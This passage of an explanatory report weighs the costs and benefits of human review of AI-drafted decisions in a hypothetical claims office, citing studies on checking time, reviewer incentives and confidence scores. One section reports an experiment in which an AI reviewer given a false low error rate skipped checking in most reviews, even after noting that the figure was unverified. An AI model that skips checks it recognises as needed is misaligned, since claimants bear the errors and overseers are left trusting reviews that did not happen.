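People can also overestimate how much time AI saves because it changes which tasks they choose to do. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If AI makes a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, the worker may count a day saved, even if nobody would have made the chart without AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the usual overestimate, or they may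 do different work.

None of these studies tested the explanations against each other. Lower effort is still a benefit, and staff may reasonably prefer a tool that makes the work easier even if the work takes just as long. But the office pays for the same number of hours, so it should not count lower effort as time saved.

### What separates the gains from the losses?

Four features seem to matter, although these studies used models of different ages and only the transcription experiment deliberately varied draft quality.

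The clearest difference is how easily a person can check the output. A programmer can test a self-contained program by running it. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* tested AI on pulling facts from published health studies, where a checker can find each answer in the text. Extraction took less than 14 minutes per study, including human review, which was 22 minutes less than by hand. The AI agreed with human extraction about 90% of the time. This was a usability study without randomisation, so the saving is less certain than in the Copilot trial. An officer checking a police report has to compare it with memory or footage, which is slower, and the draft doesn't mark what the camera's microphone missed.

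Long drafts add reading time even when they are correct. Physicians told Dartmouth's researchers that AI drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that longer drafts can contain wrong information. If wordier drafts made each review at the claims office take 50% longer, 11.25 minutes instead of 7.5, the total time per decision would rise to about 12.1 minutes, which is slower than manual work.

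As in transcription, the share of a draft that needs changing matters because a person has to read the bad parts before replacing them. An office can measure this share by saving each draft and comparing it with the finished version. That is difficult with Draft One because, according to the EFF, a digital rights group, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

People who already work fast have less to gain from AI. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well, whereas in the Copilot trial the less experienced developers benefited more. Lijo's review includes research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI helped less-skilled workers resolve 30% more customer problems per hour. The most skilled workers got little or no faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

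At the claims office, a 7.5-minute review saves time for a clerk who needs 12 minutes to write a decision. For a clerk who needs eight minutes, review and repairs would take slightly longer than writing the decision without AI, unless that clerk also checks faster than colleagues. The office could time each clerk at writing and at reviewing, and let the fastest writers keep writing their own decisions.

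## How much checking is worth paying for?

Timing people as they review and write shows which method takes less staff time, but not how much harm a wrong decision does after it reaches the claimant. The harm from one escaped error, expressed in minutes of work, is c, and it determines how long a review can take and still be worthwhile.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face the same question with parts from suppliers. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises it. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

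In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and would have paid $30 to take apart and repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500, so checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05% were wrong. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked them all.

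The rule is to inspect either every part or none because it is based on every part being equally likely to be bad, so whichever option is cheaper for one part is cheaper for all of them. Inspecting a random half costs the average of the two options, so it is never the cheapest choice.

When defects are rare, a sample can reveal that the defect rate has changed, but it does little to keep bad parts out. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) considers a supplier with three bad parts in a million. A factory would have to inspect 760 of the 1,000 parts in a delivery to raise the chance that the delivery is free of defects from 99.6% to 99.9%.

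Deming's rule covers one type of part and assumes that the factory has spares. It also assumes that the factory tests the finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail and a good part never does, and that the defect rate, p, is stable. Several of these assumptions fail for claim decisions. Nobody tests a decision after it goes out, so an error may surface months later in an appeal, or never. A new version of the model or a different mix of claims can change p.

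Drafts also differ in how likely they are to be wrong, and an office that can tell which ones are risky can do better than checking all or none of them. Whether it can tell depends on the tool. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI on six kinds of document work from financial services and found that when a tool gave no confidence level for its answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of them.

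Deming meant full inspection to last only until the process improved. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, analysed several cases in which full inspection saved money, as the rule predicted. In some, the process did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. An office that starts reviewing every draft should therefore plan for the possibility that it can never stop.

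### When reviewers miss errors

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect, so it needs adapting for human reviewers. Without review, a draft costs p × c on average. With review, reading, repairs and escaped errors add up to:

V + p × d × R + p × (1 − d) × c

Review is worth paying for if this is less than p × c, which simplifies to:

p × d × (c − R) > V

Catching an error saves the office c − R, because the office avoids c but spends R redoing the draft. If reviewers caught every error, this would be Deming's rule with c − R in place of k₂.

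The claims office's five-minute review catches 75% of errors, so it is worth doing if an escaped error wastes more than about 95 minutes. If an escaped error wastes 373 minutes, the review is worth doing as long as the model gets more than 1.85% of drafts wrong. That threshold would fall to 1.4% if the reviewer caught every error in the same five minutes.

### How long should a review last?

This condition shows whether a review of a given length is worthwhile, but not which length is best. Lijo derives the best length, and the reasoning comes down to the value of one more minute. On the detection curve from earlier, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is the share of drafts that still contain one, divided by κ. Each error found saves c − R. The reviewer should stop when another minute of reading saves only one minute, which happens when the share of drafts still wrong has fallen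 to:

q† = κ / (c − R)

The best checking time is then:

V* = κ × ln(p / q†)

If p is already below q†, the best checking time is zero.

With the office's numbers, a tolerance of 1% makes economic sense if an escaped error is as bad as losing about 373 minutes of work, or a little over six hours. In that case q† is 1%, and the best review lasts 7.5 minutes, just long enough to bring errors down to the tolerance.

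An office can also work backwards from its tolerance to the loss it implies for each escaped error. For this office, a tolerance of 2% implies a loss of about 190 minutes per error, and a tolerance of 0.1% implies about 60 hours. If nobody in the office believes the implied figure, either the tolerance is wrong or it is based on something other than that loss, such as a legal duty.

The model's error rate p does not appear in the formula for q†. As long as p is above q†, a better model therefore shortens the review but does not reduce the share of decisions that go out wrong. If a new version cuts p from 8% to 4%, the best review shortens from 7.5 minutes to 5, and 1% of decisions still go out wrong. The office stops reading drafts only when p drops below 1%, and from then on further improvement reduces the errors that claimants see.

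Making errors quicker to find improves both speed and accuracy. If good source links cut κ by a third, the best review would last six minutes and leave 0.67% of decisions wrong.

These results depend on the idealised curve and on a reviewer who knows p. Nobody has tested with human reviewers whether better models leave the rate of errors that escape review unchanged. An office can also use a better model to reduce errors instead of review time. If it kept the 7.5-minute review after p fell to 4%, only 0.5% of decisions would be wrong, and the total loss from review and errors would be only 0.7 minutes per decision above the minimum.

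### What each option costs

The next table uses 373 minutes for c and adds the cost of escaped errors to the working time.

| Way of working | Work per decision (minutes) | Wrong decisions | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed use | 0 | 8% | 29.8 |
| Five-minute review | 5.72 | 2% | 13.2 |
| 7.5-minute review | 8.34 | 1% | 12.1 |
| Ten-minute review | 10.90 | 0.5% | 12.8 |
| Manual work | 12.00 | 0.8% | 15.0 |

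Skipping review takes none of the office's time but is by far the most expensive choice. The three reviews differ little in total cost, so the office can choose a sensible length without knowing c precisely.

The 7.5-minute review lets through slightly more errors than manual work, so counting the harm from errors reduces its advantage from 3.66 minutes to 2.9. The model's break-even error rate falls from 16.6%, when only time counted, to about 14.5%.

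If reviewers caught only a third of errors in five minutes, the review length with the lowest total burden would be 10.5 minutes. It would leave 3.4% of decisions wrong and bring the total to 23.8 minutes, far more than manual work.

Few offices can be confident that an escaped error costs 373 minutes. The next table keeps the 7.5-minute review and changes c.

| Cost of an escaped error (minutes) | Unreviewed use | 7.5-minute review | Manual work | Cheapest |
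|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 12.5 | Unreviewed use |
| 119 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 13.0 | Unreviewed use or review |
| 373 | 29.8 | 12.1 | 15.0 | Review |
| 1,830 | 146 | 26.6 | 26.6 | Review or manual work |
| 5,000 | 400 | 58.3 | 52.0 | Manual work |

Review takes the least total time of the three options when c is between about two and 30 hours per escaped error. A rough estimate of c is therefore often enough, and an office that puts it between five and ten hours doesn't need a more exact number.

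The upper limit of 1,830 minutes is an example of what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, which is the minutes a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. Lijo estimates this at about 48 minutes for the consulting task mentioned earlier that the model did badly. AI was therefore worth using on that task only if the firm could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Doing the whole task by hand took about 38 minutes.

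The office could also lengthen the review when errors do serious damage. If each escaped error meant a loss of 5,000 minutes, the best review length under the formula would be 17 minutes. That would leave 0.07% of decisions wrong and bring the total to 21.5 minutes, less than half the total for manual work.

But reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors. If they can never catch more than 87.5%, extra review time doesn't help and manual work is the better choice. An office with expensive errors therefore needs to know the highest share its reviewers can catch.

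### Why an average fails for rare disasters

So far, c has been an average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 escaped errors each do harm worth 173 minutes, and one does harm worth 200,000 minutes because a family loses its home. The average is about 373 minutes. An office that has traced 200 escaped errors has an 82% chance of never having seen the disaster, in which case it would estimate c at 173 minutes. Using the formula, it would then read each draft for 4.6 minutes and accept 2.2% wrong decisions, more than twice the rate it would accept if it used the true average.

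Even a correct average may be the wrong basis for deciding how much to check. Lijo's model is risk-neutral, so it treats one loss of 373,000 minutes as being as bad as 1,000 losses of 373 minutes. But a small firm has good reason to fear the single large loss more if it would cause bankruptcy. Errors can also arrive together, as when an update makes the AI misread the same rule in every claim. The office could then face hundreds of appeals in one week, even if the yearly average is unchanged.

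Adding up minutes also offsets one person's loss with another's gain. The office saves time while the claimant loses an income, and if the harm is irreversible, no amount of time saved elsewhere makes up for it. Baudin raises a related problem in manufacturing, where most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

These errors are better handled with a separate limit, such as the 0.1% on wrongful refusals suggested earlier, and a check that looks only for them. Average cost is still a suitable measure for ordinary mistakes. If no affordable check can meet the separate limit, the office should keep the model away from decisions that could cause that kind of harm, even if using it would cost less on average.

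### The cost of trusting the model too much

A reviewer who underestimates the error rate p will stop reading too early. Suppose the office's reviewers believe the model gets 4% of drafts wrong when the true rate is 8%. They will read for 5 minutes instead of 7.5. Timesheets will show a saving of 2.6 minutes per decision, but twice as many errors will escape, and the total time spent on reading and lost to errors will rise by 1.1 minutes per decision.

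Lijo gives a general formula for this loss. If the true error rate is m times what the reviewer believes, and the reviewer still checks something, the loss per draft is:

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. Reviewers who believed the error rate was 16% would read for ten minutes and lose only an extra 0.7 minutes. The difference grows as the estimate gets further from the true rate. Reviewers who put the error rate ten times too low would not check at all and would lose nearly 18 minutes per decision, while those who put it ten times too high would lose about five. An office that is unsure of p should therefore use the high end of its estimate.

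In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the instructions counted each look at a company filing as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer behaved much as Deming's rule recommends, checking either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked everything in every review.

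Lijo then gave the model drafts of which 30% were wrong and said the error rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the model checked nothing. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified and still checked nothing.

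The experiment cannot show how strongly people would react to a false error rate. The AI reviewer had exact prices in its instructions, while people have to guess both the error rate and the harm. The AI reviewer also corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up those lines. People, however, often miss an error even when they read the sentence containing it.

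### Who pays for checking, and who bears the harm?

The calculation of the best checking time assumes that the reviewer cares about all the harm a missed error causes, but reviewers usually bear only a small part of it. They spend the time checking, while the claimant loses the money and the office handles the appeal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who intends to be careful.

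Suppose a reviewer who misses an error gets a reprimand that feels as bad as 100 minutes of extra work. By the same formula, the best choice for the reviewer is to spend 2.4 minutes on each review, which leaves 4.1% of decisions wrong. If the reprimand feels no worse than about 57 minutes of extra work, the best choice for the reviewer is not to read at all. This reviewer is not mistaken about the model, so publishing accurate error rates would not change anything.

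A reviewer who finds an error has to spend another 12 minutes rewriting the decision, which makes the problem worse. The office can remove this penalty by giving rejected drafts to someone else or by counting the rewriting time toward the reviewer's daily quota.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* analyses the conflict in a more general model. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker weighs personal rewards against effort, while the employer gains more from correct work and loses more from mistakes than the worker does. In this model, workers can rationally choose an option that leaves the employer worse off than it was before introducing AI.

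The model also predicts that a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from doing every task by hand to giving every task to AI, because if handing over one task suits the worker, so does handing over all of them. In the paper's illustrative example, people succeed at 75% of tasks and AI at 65%. The formulas imply that one fairly fast worker makes this switch when their checking ability rises just past a threshold. They then catch about 22% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to 71%.

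A more capable AI can have the same effect, because it tempts weak checkers to give up manual work. A small change in an office's tool or workload could therefore cause a large drop in checking, and occasional audits may catch it too late.

The evidence for the model is thin. The paper applies it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time and agreed fully with the experts on 15 cases instead of 17. That fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present it as an illustration rather than a test.

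An organisation can have the same conflict of interest as its reviewers. If a wrong decision creates 60 minutes of correspondence for the office and a loss equivalent to 313 minutes for the claimant, the office saves money by not reviewing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that competition pushes firms toward this choice, because they keep the gains from unchecked AI and pass much of the risk to others. An office that wants to decide fairly has to include the claimant's loss in c, and a regulator may have to require it.

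### Can pay keep reviewers careful?

Rewarding reviewers for accuracy becomes expensive when most drafts are already right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of finished work, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. With a simple bonus for each correct output, halving the error rate at least doubles the minimum payment. The reviewer can collect the bonus on nearly every draft without reading it, so only a very large bonus makes reading worthwhile.

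To make a purely self-interested reviewer read each draft for 7.5 minutes, the claims office would have to pay a bonus worth 373 minutes of wages for every correct decision. Doing the work by hand would take 12 minutes.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of drafts and paying a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one. The incentive then depends on how many errors the office plants, not on the model's own error rate. In the claims office, this would cut the expected bonus to about 25 minutes of wages per draft. That is still twice the cost of manual work, so bonuses can add to a reviewer's sense of duty but cannot replace it. The researchers tested their scheme only in calculations that assume reviewers respond exactly as the theory predicts.

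According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, rational managers may respond to this problem by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The research it describes, by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, suggests that AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses is a more attractive option because reviewers know where to look.

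The paradox is less serious for an office that only wants to keep errors within a fixed tolerance, because the share of errors its reviewers need to catch falls as the model improves. It matters most when rare errors are disastrous, because reviewers then have to stay alert through long runs of correct drafts.

Experiments suggest that paying people for accuracy partly offsets the effect of bad AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and offered AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment with 843 participants, some gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without AI got 27% to 28% right whether or not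 money was at stake. The sums were tiny and the participants had no file to check, so reviewers with real responsibilities may respond more to incentives.

People do not always put in much less effort when AI is reliable. In the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect on the quality of their own judgement was small. The researchers also cite work suggesting a larger loss of effort, including Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés.

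An office could also reward the checking itself. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, paying for observable checking makes more workers check and reduces the number of cases where AI lowers quality. Time on screen is a poor measure of checking because reviewers can leave a file open without reading it. The office could instead ask them to mark the line in the file that supports each amount, which is harder to fake but adds to the review time.

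### When expert checkers are scarce

The calculations so far use the same cost per minute for reviewers and clerks. But good reviewers are often senior staff, who cost more and have other work to do. If review still takes 7.5 minutes and a reviewer's time costs over about 39% more than a clerk's, review costs more in total than manual work. A law firm may well be past that point if its partners check drafts that junior lawyers could have written.

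Raising pay does not quickly produce more experienced staff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that review capacity does not grow just because AI agents can produce more work. An office short of qualified reviewers should therefore value their time by the other work they could do, which may be worth much more than their wages.

Full review can also reduce the future supply of reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating entry-level tasks removes the training future reviewers need. Experts add to the problem when they record their knowledge in a form that can train a model to replace them. This is an economic argument rather than a measured trend, but an office can check whether it applies by asking where its next reviewers will learn to write claim decisions.

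One answer is to let trainees write some decisions by hand. If the claims office reserved a tenth of its claims for them, and they matched the usual speed and accuracy, this would take about 49 extra hours a month, using the figures above. Trainees would actually be slower and would need someone to check their work, so the office should allow more time.

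## Can part of the task be automated when the whole cannot?

Reviewers at the claims office spend most of their time on drafts that turn out to be correct. If the office can tell in advance which drafts are probably right, it could avoid much of this reading by accepting those drafts without review. Computer scientists call this approach selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases it is likely to get right.

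### When should a model decline a case?

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a rule that C. K. Chow worked out in 1970. Under this rule, a model should decline a case if the chance of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

At the claims office, declining a case means 12 minutes of manual work. If an escaped error costs 373 minutes, the threshold is 12/373, or 3.2%. But staff make errors too. Let q be the chance that a particular draft is wrong. Sending it out unread costs q × c on average, and writing the decision by hand costs H + h × c, so manual work is cheaper when:

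q > H/c + h

With the office's numbers, that is about 4%.

The rule is more useful with review as a third option. By the calculations in the previous section, it is cheapest to accept a draft unread if its chance of error is below 1%, review it if the chance is between 1% and about 14.5%, and write the decision by hand if the chance is higher.

Few models reliably estimate the chance of error in each draft. The office can start with a score that only ranks drafts by how likely they are to be right, because it can audit drafts at each score level and count the errors. Researchers plot the error rate against coverage, which is the share of cases the model keeps. As the model keeps fewer cases, the error rate falls steadily if the score is good and stays flat if it is useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the aim as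 keeping as many cases as possible while holding the error rate among them below a fixed limit.

In a small example reported in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a model attempted each of 100 problems four times, and its most common answer was right on 62. The researchers combined seven signals that take little compute, including how closely the attempts agreed and how long they were, into one confidence score. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, an error rate of 6% compared with 38% across all 100. The score hardly helped separate right from wrong answers in the other half, where 6 of the next 25 were right and 9 of the last 25. With only 50 answers in the top half, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

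### The claims office divides its work

Suppose the office finds a score that marks 60% of its drafts as confident and 40% as uncertain. The error rate is 0.9% among the confident drafts and 18.65% among the uncertain ones, so it is still 8% overall. The office sends out the confident drafts unread and has staff write the other decisions from scratch.

Each month, 54 of the 6,000 high-confidence drafts lead to wrong decisions, and staff make 32 errors in the other 4,000 decisions. The total is 86 wrong decisions, or 0.86%, which is within the 1% tolerance. Manual work averages 4.8 minutes per claim across all claims. The table still uses 373 minutes for c.

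| Way of working | Work per decision (minutes) | Wrong decisions | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 12.0 | 0.8% | 15.0 |
| Full review, 7.5 minutes | 8.3 | 1% | 12.1 |
| Confident drafts unread, the rest by hand | 4.8 | 0.86% | 8.0 |

The split takes 800 hours a month, compared with about 1,390 for full review and 2,000 for manual work. Reviewing the uncertain drafts would not reduce the hours further, because their error rate is 18.65% and manual work is faster than review above 14.5%.

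Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from the cost of building models. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to stop at a moderately accurate model and pay people to finish the work. They tested this with computer vision data and argue, without measuring it, that it also applies to language models.

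### What the split depends on

To stay within 100 wrong decisions a month, the office can accept errors in at most 1.13% of the confident drafts. If the score were useless, 8% of those drafts and 5.1% of all decisions would be wrong.

The office has to test the cut-off on drafts it didn't use to choose it, as with a new prompt. Because 0.9% is so close to 1.13%, a convincing test would take roughly 12,000 confident drafts, or two months' supply. A stricter cut-off would send more claims to people but would be easier to prove safe.

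A new version of the model could change what a given score means, and staff would not notice in their daily work because nobody reads the high-confidence drafts. To catch this, the office could have auditors read a random 300 of them each month. They would find about three errors a month if the error rate was still 0.9% and six if it had risen to 2%, so a rise of that size would take two or three months to become clear.

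The average error rate among confident drafts can also hide a high error rate for one group of claimants. If 300 of these drafts involved foreign documents and 10% of those were wrong, they would account for 30 of the 54 errors. The office could send all claims with foreign documents to staff, whatever their score. This would take 60 more hours a month and reduce wrong decisions from 86 to about 58.

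The example also assumes that staff are as fast and accurate on the uncertain claims as on the others. Claims that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If all 80 errors that staff make in a month of manual work fell on the uncertain claims, the split would produce 134 wrong decisions and exceed the tolerance. If those claims also took 18 minutes each instead of 12, the total time would be 12.2 minutes per decision, about the same as full review.

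Learning to defer, a family of methods, deals with part of this problem by training the routing rule on people's past decisions as well as the model's, so that each case goes to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to get it right. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that these methods assume people's behaviour doesn't change. Staff who receive only difficult claims may become more careful, or more tired, than they were when the office collected its records.

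*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) explains why such records are necessary. A rule that combines two parties' probability estimates without information about how those estimates are related will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This is true even if each party's estimates are accurate on average. So the office needs a sample of claims that both the model and the staff have decided, with the correct answer for each.

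### How good are models' confidence scores?

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested this on 20 models and found large differences in how well it worked.

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 98.7% |
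| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 55.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence scores were misleading. Only 11.3% of the answers in its most confident tenth were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed high confidence in almost every answer, so its scores could not separate good answers from bad ones. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the results show that a highly accurate model may still not give useful confidence scores.

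Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate of 7.3% is close to the 8% of the office's model, so its results can indicate how well a realistic confidence score would work. If the office let such a model decide the 30% of claims it was most confident about and did the rest by hand, 0.95% of all decisions would be wrong and the average claim would take 8.4 minutes. Reviewing every draft from the same model would take 7.9 minutes per claim. The office would do better to review the model's drafts for the other 70%, 9.9% of which would be wrong before review. The average would then fall to about 6.9 minutes, one minute less than with full review. The 60/40 example saves three and a half minutes per claim, so it assumes an unusually good score.

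A model can also check and score its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with small models. One of them could answer 46% of school science questions at a 10% error rate using self-check scores, compared with less than 1% using the average probability of the words in its answer. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, self-checking helped much less, and a score based on the total probability of the words did better. The researchers warn that self-checking can do harm if it gives higher confidence to wrong answers.

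Developers can train models to give confidence scores that rank answers better. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding each answer's confidence separately pushes scores toward 0 or 1, which leaves few differences to rank answers by. Its method compares confidence across questions and keeps more answers at low error rates. An office that buys access to a model cannot retrain it this way, but it can build a score from its own audited drafts, using signals such as agreement between repeated attempts.

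### Is it better to divide the cases or decide them together?

In a split, either the model or a person decides each case alone. Under full review, a person decides every case after seeing the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues compared these approaches in a fact-checking experiment. In its main stage, 2,000 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

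| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI decided a statement if its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. In the AI's ranges, people who saw the estimate did worse than if they had followed it. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge helped. Dividing the statements this way also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

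Participants made mistakes mainly because they were too sure of their own information. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

People have less to contribute when the model is better. The researchers used their results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve accuracy over the AI alone by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3. Having people decide every statement with the AI's help would reduce accuracy from 86.4% to 83%. The researchers assumed that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

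Professionals also have trouble combining AI predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Confident predictions improved their performance, but uncertain ones made it worse. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved their performance.

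The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers calculated that the best policy would give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would be involved in only about half the cases.

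The study has limits. It judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test, and it considered one condition at a time. The AI gave probabilities, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the result applies to generative AI, which writes drafts.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people count shared evidence twice. If the person already knows most of the AI's evidence, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. In the paper's data, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have done better than people working with it. A reviewer at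 the claims office reads the same file as the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different information.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked better where people outperformed the AI on its own.

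That last finding is encouraging for the claims office, whose staff make far fewer errors than its model. However, the search for experiments covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so most of them tested earlier kinds of AI. Their standard was also stricter than the office's, because full review only has to meet the tolerance, not beat the staff's accuracy.

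### Can the office check some steps instead of the whole?

An office can also divide the task into steps. If a claim decision has four steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all four right only 92% of the time. A model that is good at every step can therefore have an 8% error rate on the whole decision.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses where to put human checks. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps as a chain, with a person checking only the report. Each step added to the chain lowers the chance that the result is right, but giving that step to a person would break the chain and require another check. Leaving a step to AI can therefore be cheaper even if a person would do it better.

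The researchers found patterns that fit this model in data on how people use AI. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and people are more likely to use AI for the same kind of step when they also use it for the neighbouring steps. This shows that the order of steps affects where people use AI, but not that the finished work is accurate.

In the model, checking a report takes the same effort however many of the earlier steps AI did. That assumption is doubtful for claim decisions. If AI copies the wrong date from the file in the first step, the final letter can be consistent with that date, and a reviewer will catch the error only by going back to the file.

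When most errors come from one step, checking that step early can save more time than it takes. Suppose three quarters of the office's errors come from copying dates and amounts, and a clerk can check these in two minutes and catch 95% of those mistakes. The share of wrong drafts falls from 8% to 2.3%. On the detection curve, a three-minute review at the end lowers it to 1%. Including repairs, each decision takes a little over five minutes instead of 8.3, because the clerk knows where to look for most of the errors. The error causes that auditors record would show whether the office has such a step.

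### What if people work first and AI checks afterwards?

In the food aid simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a language model compares each caseworker's decision with the documents, and an experienced reviewer checks the discrepancies it flags before the state pays. The main alternative is a statistical model that picks out risky cases without showing what might be wrong with them. Using only the statistical model's risk scores cost about seven times as much as combining them with the language model's flags.

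Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags are real, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Correcting one error therefore takes about eight minutes of reviewing. A reviewer without a flag needs ten minutes to check one part of a case and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Even if one in three of the parts checked contained an error, each correction would take an hour. The advantage held when the researcher varied these numbers, but AI's ability to find such errors remains largely unproven. AI also cannot flag income that an applicant never disclosed, because the file contains no sign of it.

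For the claims office, this arrangement improves accuracy but saves no time, because staff still write every decision. It would be most useful if staff working alone made more errors than the tolerance allows, as in the earlier example of 150 errors a month. If all of those errors were visible in the file and the simulation's assumptions held, the checks would correct 96 and leave 54, or 0.54% of decisions, while adding only 12.5 hours of work.

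### Can an AI checker take over some of the reviewing?

An AI checker could read the model's drafts before a person does. In Litvak's test on psychology papers with planted errors, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors, the weakest caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

The systems still missed some of the same errors. If each of the 11 listed systems had missed errors independently at its own rate, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 cases. Instead, all 11 missed the same seven of the 100 errors. An office should therefore measure the catch rate of a group of checkers directly instead of calculating it from their separate rates.

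Litvak did not measure false positives, which are flags on correct work. The best system caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments may have been right, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked them.

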